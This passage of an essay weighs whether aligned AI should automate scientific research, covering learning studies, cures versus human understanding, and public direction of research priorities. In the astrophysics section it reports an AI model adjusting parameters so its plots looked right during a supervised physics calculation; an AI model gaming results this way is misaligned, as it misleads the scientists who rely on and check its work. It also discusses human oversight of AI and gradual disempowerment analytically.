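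Students in the classes that started immediately improved by about 0.32 standard deviations relative to the others on exams without AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The true effect could plausibly be between 0.06 and 0.59 standard deviations. Li and colleagues could not tell which of the designs worked, and nearly all the courses were in applied science and mathematics.

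Even an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, although cheating on that test may explain about a fifth of the difference. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The benefit faded for students who had the AI write for them, but only about one in eleven AI users did this. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

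AI tutors also compare well with human teachers. The Harvard Gazette (2024) describes a trial that Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller ran with 194 physics students. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports that the students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from a class built on the same teaching methods. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the mathematics platform Eedi tested 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils who had made a mistake got either a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with an AI whose messages a human tutor approved or edited. The first question of the next topic was answered correctly by 56% of those with hints, 61% of those with human tutors, and 66% of those with the AI. The difference between the AI and the human tutors could be due to chance.

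Some experts have also learned from AI at the frontier of research, as Dana Moshkovitz and her colleagues did when an AI model helped them with the Unique Games proof. The computational biologist Matthew Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* that today's chess grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study with engines, although the engines often play moves that no human fully understands.

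### How far this applies to scientists

The two sets of results are compatible. People tend to learn more when they use AI to help them think, and less when it does the thinking for them. The experiments are evidence against the idea that AI inevitably makes people worse at understanding things. An aligned AI could teach by helping people think for themselves.

These results are weaker evidence about scientists. The programmers spent an hour on Trio, whereas a scientist trains for years, and nobody has run an experiment that long. Experts may also respond differently from beginners. Contractor and Reyes mention a study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later did better work without it, while junior lawyers did not. If science is similar, today's professors could learn a great deal from AI while their students never developed the same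 expertise.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it would be hard to notice if AI were eroding skills at scale. Controlled studies can measure whether people are acquiring skills, but only for a few people at a time. Records of AI use cover millions of people but contain little about what they can do alone. Nobody has proved that such erosion is happening.

Motivation is a bigger difference. The students in these trials had exams to pass or money to win, and the AI helped them towards something they still had to do themselves. Under full automation, nobody would have to do science. Shen and Tamkin saw how tempting it is to skip the work. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite more explicit instructions. Those people were paid to finish a task, not to learn. People who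 studied science out of curiosity would have less reason to cheat, but there might be far fewer of them.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that had used AI. Teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams, while the number of established scientists fell much less. Fewer juniors on each team could mean fewer apprentices. But juniors who used AI were more likely to become research leaders, and did so 1.37 years sooner, so apprenticeships may have become rarer but also shorter and better.

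Hao and colleagues also found that papers using AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than an equal number of other papers. They think the main reason is that AI works best where data is already plentiful. Papers that built on an AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. This matters because collective understanding depends on people questioning and extending each other's work as well as the work of a few stars.

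Hao and colleagues could not establish that AI caused these differences, and most of their data covers methods older than today's chatbots. The narrowing also reflects choices that human scientists make with their careers in mind. An aligned AI that chose its own questions would not need to chase citations and could deliberately explore subjects with little data. The narrowing is therefore a much weaker reason to worry about full automation than about science that people and AI do together.

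### When results arrive faster than people can learn them

Even good students with a perfect teacher can learn only a limited amount. Suppose that AI produces 1,000 major results a year and people can absorb 200 a year. These figures, like all those in the table below, are invented. After five years, people understand 1,000 of the 5,000 results, or 20%. If output instead doubles every year, 31,000 results appear in the same five years, and people understand about 3% of them.

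| Results per year | Results people can absorb per year | Total after five years | Understood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1,000, doubling yearly | 200 | 31,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 1,000, doubling yearly | Up to 2,000 | 31,000 | 9,000 | 29% |
| 1,000, doubling yearly | 200, doubling yearly | 31,000 | 6,200 | 20% |
| 1,000, doubling yearly | 200, falling by a fifth yearly | 31,000 | about 670 | 2% |

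The third row assumes that AI teaching lets people absorb ten times as much. That helps a lot at first, but if output keeps doubling, the share falls below 2% by the tenth year. To hold the share at a fifth, as in the fourth row, the amount people learn would have to double every year, reaching more than 100,000 major results in the tenth year. No teacher could get human minds as they are now to absorb that much. If AI keeps getting faster, people will almost certainly understand a shrinking share of what is known.

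But in the first four rows, people also understand more each year than the year before. Their total depends on how much they can absorb and barely on how fast the AI works, so the last row is the worrying one. There, fewer people train each year, so the field learns a fifth less each time and will never absorb more than 1,000 results in total. Once old specialists start to die or forget what they knew, the amount that people understand will fall. This kind of loss happens only if people stop learning science, and faster AI research alone would not cause it.

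Counting results also gives a minor lemma the same weight as the Riemann hypothesis. If depth makes understanding valuable, people who learned the 200 results that explained the most would lose much less than the percentages suggest. Heidari and Mohseni would prioritize findings that many others depend on and those whose failure would do serious harm. Carter proposes AI systems built to explain discoveries instead of making them. Such systems could help people choose which results to learn, as well as learn them.

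The premise that full automation would greatly reduce understanding is therefore almost certainly true of the share of science that people understand. Whether it also holds for the total amount they understand depends on how many people would still study science with no prospect of contributing to it. Chess players still study, but they do it to beat each other, and science may not offer a similar motive.

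### Whether relying on AI is any different from relying on people

Scientists have always depended on work they don't understand. The philosopher John Hardwig wrote about this dependence in 1985, and *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) cites him for the point that a single result can now require more knowledge and equipment than any one person has. Perhaps scientists can rely on an AI in the same way.

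Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that relying on AI doesn't fit the usual view of trust among scientists. On that view, scientists who depend on each other need trust, and they can trust only those who answer for their actions. An AI doesn't answer for its actions, and if nobody can follow how it works, no human can fully vouch for it either. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that reliability is enough. His example is AlphaFold2, an AI that predicts protein shapes. Biologists can't see how it arrives at a prediction, but they can rely on it if trustworthy researchers have tested it well.

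Ortmann is probably right about when people may believe an AI, but his answer depends on someone doing the testing, and under full automation the AI would also judge the results. People could keep judging the results without understanding most of science, since someone can compare a predicted protein shape with a measured one without knowing why the protein folds that way.

For the same reason, Hardwig's answer does not show that people would go on understanding science if all its results were unexplained AI results. His point does make it reasonable to use such a result. Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but no one understands an unexplained AI result the way a statistician understands the method a biologist borrows.

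### Skills that people have already given up

People have been losing skills to machines for a long time. An engineer with a calculator may forget how to work out a square root by hand. But her understanding no longer depends on that skill, so she still knows what a square root is and would notice if the calculator gave 70 as the square root of 50.

Researchers who learned statistics by hand before switching to software still know when a test is inappropriate, but those who have only used software may not, and so may publish results from the wrong test. Losing skills like this is safe only while someone else, such as the people who write the software, keeps them.

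Heidari and Mohseni reply that understanding is a matter of degree, and that they care whether a practice moves a community towards more understanding or less. This standard is sensible because it lets scientists drop hand calculation and still worry about students who never learn to interpret data. But small losses could add up unnoticed if each generation compared itself only with the one before, and not with the people who could do the science themselves. An aligned AI might notice the loss, and it could keep teaching the old skills to anyone willing to learn, but it is less clear whether people could recover a skill that nobody had practised for decades.

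### Understanding as a check on AI

People's own understanding protects them when they cannot be sure that an AI is safe. Heidari and Mohseni point out that an AI with an excellent record may still fail on a new kind of problem or have aims of its own. People cannot rule this out by asking the same AI, so they need a check that does not depend entirely on it. The bug-finding scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment are therefore more troubling than the other scores, because people who learn with AI may be worst at the skill they most need for supervising it.

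People can check some results without understanding them well. A proof checker can verify a proof that no person can follow, and a clinical trial can establish that a drug works before anyone knows how. Understanding helps most with questions that tests can't answer directly. A two-year trial can't show what a drug does after thirty years, but someone who understands how the drug works might foresee it.

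An aligned AI would be trying to foresee it too, and by assumption would do so better. It could still make honest mistakes, which human reviewers might catch because they think differently, but the benefit would be small. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in 10,000 of the AI's results contains a serious mistake it has missed, and that people catch a tenth of such mistakes in the results they understand. The 31,000 results in the earlier example would contain about three mistakes. People would understand only 3% of the results, so they would have roughly a one in a hundred chance of catching even one mistake. They could improve the odds by concentrating on the most dangerous results, but a second AI, built independently of the first, would probably catch more.

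Even if an aligned AI did the rest of science, some people would still have to understand how AI systems work and how to test them, for as long as anyone kept building new ones. An AI's word that it is aligned gives people no assurance, and an AI that passed every test this year may have a successor next year that would fail. This is a good reason for people to keep practising that one part of science. It would not require anyone to understand cosmology or cell biology, except where a test of the AI involved them.

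## What slower progress would cost

If an AI working alone would find a cure years sooner than people could, insisting that people take part would mean that more patients die of the disease before it can be cured. Someone who believes that understanding is good in itself can still find this objection decisive.

If a hypothetical disease killed 600,000 people a year, and research led by AI would cure it in 5 years while research led by people would take 15, the slower route would mean 6 million more deaths. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Tristan Harris, whose mother died of cancer, says that people who want AI to move faster speak of an "invisible graveyard" of those it could have saved.

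In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building an AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. In his simplest model, people now alive would live another 40 years on average without such an AI, and about 1,400 years if it kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Building it would then lengthen the average life even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would refuse that gamble, and Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the model. But an aligned AI removes that risk, so patients would be waiting for treatments only because other people wanted to take part in the research.

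The difference may be less than ten years. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told investors that AI could cure cancer within a decade, and that doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach called this impossible. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, Pierson, whose students use AI to analyse medical data, argues that a lack of intelligence is only one of many barriers to a cure. She points out that even AlphaFold has not yet revolutionised drug development. If trials of the hypothetical cure take eight years, whoever designs the cure, AI-led research could shorten the fifteen years by at most seven. A cure seven years sooner would still save 4.2 million lives.

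### Togelius's answer

In December 2025 a panel at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, discussed how to replace people at every level of science. The computer scientist Julian Togelius, who works on similar AI methods, called this evil. He said automation would deprive the young researchers in the room of an activity they loved and a key source of meaning in their lives. In *Please, don't automate science!*, Togelius (2025) recalls that a panellist asked whether he would put the joy of doing science ahead of a cure for cancer. Togelius answered that people would cure cancer eventually, and that a faster cure was not worth it "if that means we can never do science again".

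Togelius likes AI tools that make scientists more productive, but he opposes "strong" automation, which would leave people with nothing useful to contribute. Doing science as a hobby, far from the frontier, would not console him, because he finds playing games much less meaningful than adding to human knowledge.

He weighs a delay against a permanent loss. A late cure still arrives, but if people can no longer contribute to science, they and all their descendants lose that chance forever.

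This looks different to a patient like Elena, who has the disease in the example and whose doctors expect her to live another eight years. The AI's cure would come in time to save her. The human researchers' cure would come seven years after her death, so her loss would be permanent too. If people have to lead all medical research, later cures will also be delayed.

Elena might still agree with Togelius. Pierson, who carries a mutation that puts her at high risk of cancer, would still prefer AI to advance more slowly. But Pierson is speaking about a risk to herself. One reader of *In defence of the human agency*, which took Togelius's side, replied that he could understand somebody accepting a risk of cancer for a more meaningful life but didn't want them to "push such choice on me". Another reader pointed out that most people never do cancer research or anything else as intellectually satisfying,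 so to them cancer is only a danger. If the ten-year delay let ten million scientists keep meaningful work, six people would die for every ten scientists who benefited.

Democracies accept some deaths on principle. For example, they don't force healthy people into drug trials, although this would speed up cures. That rule protects people from being used for someone else's benefit. A scientist isn't being used when an AI cures a disease before she does, so the rule doesn't support slowing research for her sake.

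Some of Togelius's allies have a larger loss in mind. *In defence of the human agency* predicts that people would become well-kept pets, and Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, argues that a vague promise of curing disease isn't worth permanently sidelining most of humanity. It might well not be. But an AI could cure Elena's disease without taking over schools, courts or parliaments, so refusing the cure is a poor way to keep people from being sidelined. *In defence of the human agency* is more persuasive in its complaint that people use cancer to argue for automating everything. Six million deaths are a reason to let AI take over research on one disease, but not the study of galaxies.

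### Using the cure first and explaining it later

People can avoid most of these deaths without giving up on understanding. If the AI finds the cure in year 5, doctors can start using it then, and scientists can spend the next ten years working out why it works. Human researchers only lose the chance to discover the cure themselves.

The table compares this with other arrangements, again using invented figures. It assumes that explaining the cure ties up laboratories and so delays the cure for an equally deadly disease by three months. It also assumes that research takes three years longer if people must understand each step before the AI takes the next.

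| Arrangement | Cure in use after | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads, and nobody explains the cure | 5 years | None |
| AI leads, and people explain the cure later | 5 years | 150,000, from the other disease |
| AI leads, but people must understand each step first | 8 years | 1.8 million |
| People lead | 15 years | 6 million |

Explaining the cure later avoids more than 97% of the deaths that slower, human-led research would cause, but the remaining 150,000 are still a lot. They result mainly from explanation using money, laboratories and trial patients that the next cure needs. The researchers' time matters less, because the AI doesn't need their help to find that cure. An aligned AI could reduce the deaths by explaining what it had already worked out and leaving the extra experiments until the laboratories had room for them.

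Using a treatment that nobody understands also carries risks, but doctors have long done it. William Morton demonstrated ether anaesthesia in 1846. According to *From molecule to oblivion*, researchers presumed for the next hundred years that anaesthetics acted on the fatty membranes of cells, and it took a study in 1978 to convince them that the targets were proteins. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* reports that it is still unclear which of these targets matter most. *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors* adds that after more than 160 years of routine use, researchers had not agreed on what defines the anaesthetised state. If surgeons had waited for an explanation, patients would have endured surgery without anaesthesia all that time.

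Lithium has a similar history. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported its effects in 1949, and *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* describes it as the first choice for preventing relapses in bipolar disorder, though nobody has fully explained how it works. There may be no single explanation. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* suggests that such a simple ion may act in many ways at once, and that bipolar disorder may be several illnesses. So even when people promise to explain a treatment later, they may never be able to. Lithium can be toxic, but doctors manage the danger by measuring its level in the patient's blood, which they can do without knowing how it steadies mood.

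These two drugs are famous successes, but others have done great harm. Around 1960, doctors gave pregnant women thalidomide for nausea, and thousands of children were born with severe defects. Better testing could have revealed the danger long before anyone knew how the drug damaged an embryo, and an aligned AI would insist on such tests. Some risk would remain, but for a patient in Elena's position it is much smaller than the risk of waiting.

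### Which replies survive if the AI is aligned

Heidari and Mohseni give four replies to the charge that human-led research leads to avoidable deaths. Their main reply is that their rules cover what scientists may record as *understood*, not which treatments doctors may use. Doctors can use a treatment as soon as it passes its trials, even if no one can explain how it works, as they did with anaesthetics and lithium. It counts as a verified finding until people can explain it.

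This reply works just as well if the AI is aligned, but it covers only what happens after someone has found the cure. Heidari and Mohseni let AI propose candidate treatments, but by default they want researchers to choose which ones to pursue, use only methods they understand and judge for themselves what the results mean. Each step could delay the discovery, and that delay is the source of the 1.8 million deaths in the table.

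Heidari and Mohseni also argue that when people use what nobody understands, they lose the ability to anticipate, contest and correct the consequences. An aligned AI would take over most of the anticipating and correcting, but people would still need to contest some uses of a treatment. If a government proposed giving a drug to every newborn, for example, parents would be entitled to argue about it. They would mostly need to know what the drug would do to their children, and an honest AI could tell them that without teaching them the chemistry.

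The most dramatic argument for accepting slower progress is that humanity's survival may depend on people being able to rebuild or replace the systems they rely on. Alignment doesn't fully answer this, since a war or a long power failure could disable even a perfectly aligned AI. But the argument supports keeping enough people who know how to make vaccines and run a power grid as insurance, which doesn't require delaying any cures.

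The last reply is their concession that speed may come before understanding in an extreme emergency. On what they call the urgent-need track, AI could do all the investigation and interpretation if a faster result would save many lives. They set four conditions:

- the stakes are exceptional;
- the people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide democratically to set understanding aside;
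- researchers disclose that this has happened;
- the results get priority when people later work on understanding them.

People would also still decide which questions matter and what the results mean for them.

An aligned AI makes this track more useful, because people have less to fear from letting it work alone. But it is hard to say which stakes are exceptional. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. If 600,000 deaths a year are enough, many major diseases qualify, and the exception becomes the normal way of doing medical research. If not, somebody has to explain to Elena why her disease doesn't qualify.

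The democratic decision also takes time. The hypothetical disease kills 50,000 people a month, so a six-month debate would lead to 300,000 more deaths if research waited for the vote. A legislature could avoid this delay by deciding in advance which kinds of disease qualify. AI would then lead research on serious diseases by default, while people set the priorities and studied the results afterwards. This seems the right arrangement for medicine, and it keeps much of what Heidari and Mohseni want to protect.

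### Medicine and astrophysics

Nobody dies if people take fifteen years to map a galaxy. In *Why do we do astrophysics?*, the astrophysicist David Hogg (2026) writes that his field has no "clinical value", by which he means practical use of any kind. His test is whether practical work depends on a science's specific results. If biologists are wrong about a protein, a drug based on their work will fail, but it makes no difference to anyone's life whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. Hogg admits one exception, the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth.

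In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, the cosmologist Minas Karamanis (2026) imagines two PhD students, Alice and Bob, who each spend a year on a routine project. Alice reads the papers, makes mistakes and fixes them. Bob has an AI agent do the reading, debugging and writing. They publish equally good papers, but only Alice has learned to do astrophysics. Karamanis thinks the real purpose of the year is to train a scientist. He accepts that medicine is different, because a cure for Alzheimer's disease would be invaluable whoever found it.

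Part of Karamanis's case depends on AI being unreliable. He describes how the physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Anthropic's Claude through a real calculation and caught it adjusting parameters to make its plots look right. Schwartz could do this because he had decades of experience, which Karamanis worries Bob will never gain. But an aligned AI that was better than Schwartz at physics would not need his supervision. Most astrophysics students go on to other technical jobs, and such an AI could do those jobs too. The remaining reason for the training is that it is good for Alice herself. Hogg holds that this is the proper reason to take on a student anyway, since people are always the ends of research and never merely the means.

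Hogg even claims that astrophysicists don't do their work to find answers. If they only wanted answers, he argues, they could get rich in finance and pay a team to find them, as the hedge-fund founder Jim Simons did. At most, this shows what astrophysicists want. Taxpayers may want to know how the universe began and not care who finds out. Some astrophysicists also disagree with Hogg. In *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol 2026), Cecilia Garraffo, who leads an AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, says that she loves chasing the truth, and that hiding it so that people can feel they discovered it is "very narcissistic, in a way". Her colleague Rafael Martínez-Galarza, however, sees no point in rushing to understand the universe if it means a step back in human experience.

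A happier possibility is that AI could take over the writing of papers and free astrophysicists to do astrophysics again, as Rao (2026) suggests in reply to Hogg in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*. But Rao assumes that AI cannot do original astrophysics, which is already doubtful. Sokol describes ChatGPT solving in minutes a problem about the motion of a galaxy's spiral arms that had held up Alyssa Goodman's group for years.

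Human research is valuable even in fields with practical uses. Understanding how a cell works is at least as worthwhile as understanding how galaxies cluster, and it may interest more people. If people should keep astrophysics because nothing practical depends on it, they seem to have no reason to keep medicine. Hogg partly accepts this, saying that where a science does have clinical value "there might be room for debate". Practical uses matter because they determine how much harm is done by letting people go first. A late answer in astrophysics does so little harm that even a modest benefit to the researchers can justify it. In medicine, people would die because of the delay, so the AI should go first and people should learn from what it finds.

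A single field can include both pure and practical research. Hogg describes biology as ranging from pure understanding, such as how a cell moves, to treatments for cancer. People could keep some of the pure research for themselves, but an AI looking for a cancer drug may need to know how cells move, and it should not have to wait for people to find out.

### Who would pay

Karamanis admits that research whose main product is the researcher is "a hard sell to a funding agency". Hogg regards nearly all astrophysics grants as gifts, which scientists have a duty to spend efficiently. He sees that this duty conflicts with his view that people are the ends of research, and he doesn't think astrophysicists can simply ignore an AI that does something important more efficiently.

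Some funders already support research more to train people than to get results. According to Hogg, the Max Planck Society in Germany funds astrophysics explicitly because it trains a technical workforce. That reason would disappear if AI also did the work those people are trained for. Universities might still pay for research as part of an education, and governments might pay because the public loves astronomy. But Hogg concedes that the public would enjoy astrophysics done by AI almost as much. Public funding is already insecure, and Sokol reports sharp cuts to American science funding.

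Paying people to do science need not cost much. Supporting 100,000 scientists at $200,000 each would cost $20 billion a year, or about 0.02% of the world's economic output. That money could save lives if governments spent it on health instead, but so could the money they now spend on telescopes and museums. If AI also made the world much richer, the expense would be easier to afford.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for drugs without it has limited value, because AI's discoveries will soon far outnumber the results. The search could still help patients who would die before the AI arrived. Once it had arrived, a cancer charity that paid researchers to search more slowly, for the researchers' own good, would fail both its donors and its patients. But it could reasonably pay people to explain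 the cures, as Heidari and Mohseni recommend, and to teach them to the next generation of doctors.

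## Which decisions and tasks should stay with people

Even if AI leads medical research, somebody has to decide which diseases it studies first. One argument for leaving that decision to people is that they should govern themselves, whether or not they understand the science. A town that votes to build a bridge has decided for itself, even if none of its voters could design one. Understanding also doesn't guarantee self-government, since an AI could teach everyone in a country to be an excellent physicist and still leave them no say in what the country did with its physics.

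Those physicists lack what Heidari and Mohseni call collective self-determination. They think a society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue. In science this requires human direction, meaning that people who are accountable for their choices decide which questions matter and what the results mean for human ends.

### How people settle which questions matter

Suppose a city can pay for research on a rare childhood disease or on hearing loss in old age, but not both. An AI could tell the city how many people have each condition, how much they suffer and how likely the research is to succeed. But the city couldn't determine from those figures how to weigh the early deaths of a few children against the loneliness of many old people.

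Philip Kitcher addressed this problem in his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. As Heidari and Mohseni present his account, a question becomes significant through deliberation among the people it affects. At a public hearing, a deaf widower might explain that he minds the loneliness more than the silence, and a mother might describe what her son can no longer do. Some listeners would change their minds, so the city's final ranking would come partly from the hearing itself, and a survey beforehand could have missed it.

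An AI might still predict the city's choice. Suppose it correctly predicts that the city would choose research on hearing loss after a year of hearings, and it could start that research today.

On what we can call the outcome view, people should get what they would have chosen, and it makes no difference whether they choose it themselves. By this reasoning, the city loses nothing by skipping the hearings, and deaf people get their treatment a year sooner. Most of us accept this reasoning in small matters, as when a man orders his wife's usual coffee before she arrives.

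On the process view, a decision has authority over people because they made it. Heidari and Mohseni defend this view by comparing the choice of research priorities to an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

The election comparison is persuasive, but partly because we distrust the government in it. A real government that cancelled an election because it claimed to know the result would almost certainly be lying. A private example avoids this problem. Maya's parents know for certain that she will decide to marry Tom, so they sign the marriage register for her. They have picked the right man, but she still has a serious complaint because the decision was hers to make. So the process view is right about some decisions, though not about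 trivial ones like coffee. Research priorities fall in between. Heidari and Mohseni say that deliberation takes time and effort, and that communities should keep it for important decisions.

There may also be no single correct prediction of what the city would choose, which is a problem for the outcome view. The choice may depend on who speaks first, how long the hearings last and who can take time off work to attend. The AI would then have to pick which version of the hearings to predict. In doing so it would decide whose voices count, which is the kind of decision the hearings were supposed to leave to people.

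Respecting the process need not cause much delay. The AI could begin work on hearing loss at once and switch if the hearings led to a different decision. The city could also vote to let the AI set all the smaller research budgets. The AI's choices would then have the authority of that vote, as long as people could take the power back.

### Whether people decide now

Scientists and funding agencies choose most research questions today with little input from the people affected, so full automation would take away a power that most people have never used. An AI that had listened to everyone might choose questions that suit people better than the ones a committee of specialists chooses.

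Heidari and Mohseni raise this objection themselves. They reply that the failings of current practice are a reason to include more people in it rather than replace it, and they welcome AI that gathers people's preferences and proposes research agendas. This ideal is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the committee or the AI would be better in the meantime. The committee's main advantage is that people can fight it. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists protested how officials ran drug trials, and won changes to the trials and seats on the committees that planned them. People could lobby an aligned AI too, and it would listen, but they would have no power over it unless somebody could overrule it.

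Heidari and Mohseni therefore want people to set the standards for judging an AI's proposals, to give their own reasons for the ones they adopt, and to have real authority to reject the rest. When people override the AI, they should do it openly so that others can object. Heidari and Mohseni admit that human judgment can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. A committee that rejected the AI's agenda to fund its friends would be worse than the AI, but everyone could see what it had done.

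### Deciding what matters without being an expert

Mark Braverman, a Princeton mathematician and computer scientist, makes a similar argument about his own field in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026). He observes that mathematicians used to be able to judge a result mostly by whether it solved a famously hard problem or helped with one. Now that AI can produce proofs on demand, difficulty no longer shows what is worth doing, so mathematicians have to decide that openly. Outsiders accuse them of moving the goalposts, but Braverman compares them to appraisers who lower their valuation of gold after someone invents alchemy, which nobody would call cheating.

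He says that AI can help people explore and evaluate mathematics, but that a machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*". He means this in principle, so it would apply to a more capable machine too. Read strictly, the claim is hard to deny, because nothing matters to mathematicians until they care about it, and an AI can't care about it on their behalf. But mathematicians could still come to care about whatever the AI recommends, just as a teenager decides for herself which songs she likes even if an algorithm chose every song she has ever heard.

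Whether people can direct research in a subject they haven't mastered is a harder problem. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people can't just ask mathematicians for the answers they need and skip the explanations, because those who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. A minister in 1890 who wanted a better telegraph could not have asked for quantum mechanics, though physicists later used it to develop the transistor.

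An aligned AI would remove much of this difficulty, because it could tell the minister what to ask for. People also control many things they couldn't do themselves. A cancer patient can choose between surgery and radiotherapy without being able to perform either. She needs to know what each would do to her and whether her surgeon is exaggerating, which she can check by asking another doctor. If one AI were the only expert, she could not get a second opinion, and her choice would be free only to the extent that the AI presented her options fairly. An aligned AI would do that, so her choice would be real, but it would depend on the AI staying aligned.

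Braverman wants people to have more protection than that. He thinks the world will need mathematically trained people throughout industry, government and daily life as "defense in depth", or several layers of protection in case one fails. He also thinks a community can judge what matters in mathematics only if many of its members do mathematics. That would not be expensive, since he estimates that the academic research community in the United States has about 8,000 people.

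His second point is much stronger for mathematics than for medicine. Someone who has never worked through a proof is poorly placed to judge which proofs are beautiful. But the deaf widower already knows exactly what he wants from a treatment, and studying cell biology would not make that any clearer to him.

### Losing influence without a hostile AI

People could also lose their influence without ever deciding to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if no AI sought power. It points out that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without people's work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%.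 So the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people.

The mechanism begins when AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply.

1. Companies replace workers with AI, because those that insist on human staff or close human oversight lose to those that don't.
2. Less money goes to workers, so they have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits instead of taxes on people's work, so they have less reason to represent their citizens.
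4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

People might stay comfortable while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In their worst case, AI outbids people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

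There is little direct evidence for the mechanism, since every modern economy has needed people. The closest comparison may be with states that depend on oil revenue. Political scientists have long argued that such states are less accountable to their citizens, although Norway is a counterexample. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress.

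Kulveit and colleagues mention that a similar argument would apply to research, but they don't work it out. Their point that people stop learning a task once they expect AI to take it over, even before the AI can do it, fits science well. A student who expects AI to do all of biology in ten years may choose another subject now, and a university that expects the same may not replace biologists who retire. The number of human biologists could then fall without anyone deciding that it should.

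How much of this an aligned AI would prevent depends on whose wishes it follows. Suppose two drug companies each have an AI that faithfully serves its owners. Both companies' owners would like human scientists to review every study, but a company that does this alone will fall behind. The AIs would be honest about this, and they might be good at negotiating an agreement between the companies. But if either company refused, its AI would help it get ahead. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough.

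An AI that pursued what people in general want would prevent much more. It could keep producing what people need whether or not they earned wages, and warn them when a law was about to weaken their influence. People would be well off, but only because the AI pursued what they wanted. This may not matter at all on the outcome view, but on the process view people would have lost something important unless they could still change the AI's instructions.

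### The two-part test in practice

Heidari and Mohseni turn their two concerns into a test for each research task. People should hand a task to AI only if scientists could still explain and challenge the results on their own, now and in the future, and if people would still direct the research. Their advice for each stage of research is a set of defaults, which a field can change if it finds a better way to pass the test.

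Consider a study of why asthma is becoming more common among a city's children.

**Choosing the question.** The AI can suggest and rank a thousand possible causes of asthma, such as traffic, mould and gas cookers. The city's families and officials decide that asthma is a priority, and a named researcher chooses which cause to study. Heidari and Mohseni realise that nobody can tell whether she really chose mould or just accepted the AI's top suggestion, so they ask her to give her reasons and take responsibility for the choice. If the AI is much better at this than she is, she will nearly always be right to accept its suggestion, and her authority may become a formality. This seems harmless here, because whether to study mould before traffic depends mostly on which is the likelier cause. The public's authority matters much more in deciding whether the city should study asthma or repair its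 schools, because that is not mostly a factual question.

**Carrying out the research.** How much the AI can do depends on which part of the work produces the understanding. In a review of existing studies, researchers gain understanding mainly by putting the findings together, so the AI can find and sort the papers. If researchers spend months in families' homes to learn how the families live with asthma, the relationship with the families is the method, and sending an AI instead would make it a different study. In mathematics, AI can already do nearly all the work. Heidari and Mohseni accept this, but want mathematicians to remain able to reproduce the argument without the machine and extend its methods to new problems.

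The AI can do the most at the checking stage. It can rerun the analysis, test the code and trace every quotation back to an interview, as long as the researchers understand the work it is checking. It can also correct a mislabelled graph without consulting anyone. But if correcting an error makes the link with mould disappear, the researchers need to know why. When they submit the paper, an AI can check its statistics and references, but a human reviewer whose name the editor knows should judge the central argument.

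**Interpreting the results.** Heidari and Mohseni advise the researchers to form their own interpretation before they see the AI's, because people who see a suggestion first tend to stay close to it. They cite a study of automation bias among people reading mammograms. But by assumption, the AI could judge better than the researchers whether mould causes the asthma, and there is little reason to wait for their interpretation if children are ill. The AI should advise on whether the city should repair damp flats or move the families out, but leave that choice to people because it is about how they will live.

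**Training newcomers.** Students should do the formative parts of each stage without AI until their teachers judge them competent. This has some support from experiments in which learners did worse after AI had done their work for them. Supervisors can enforce this rule because they see their students at work, whereas nobody can see what an established researcher does alone. Heidari and Mohseni also want universities to reward mentors for what their students go on to do rather than for the number of papers they write together.

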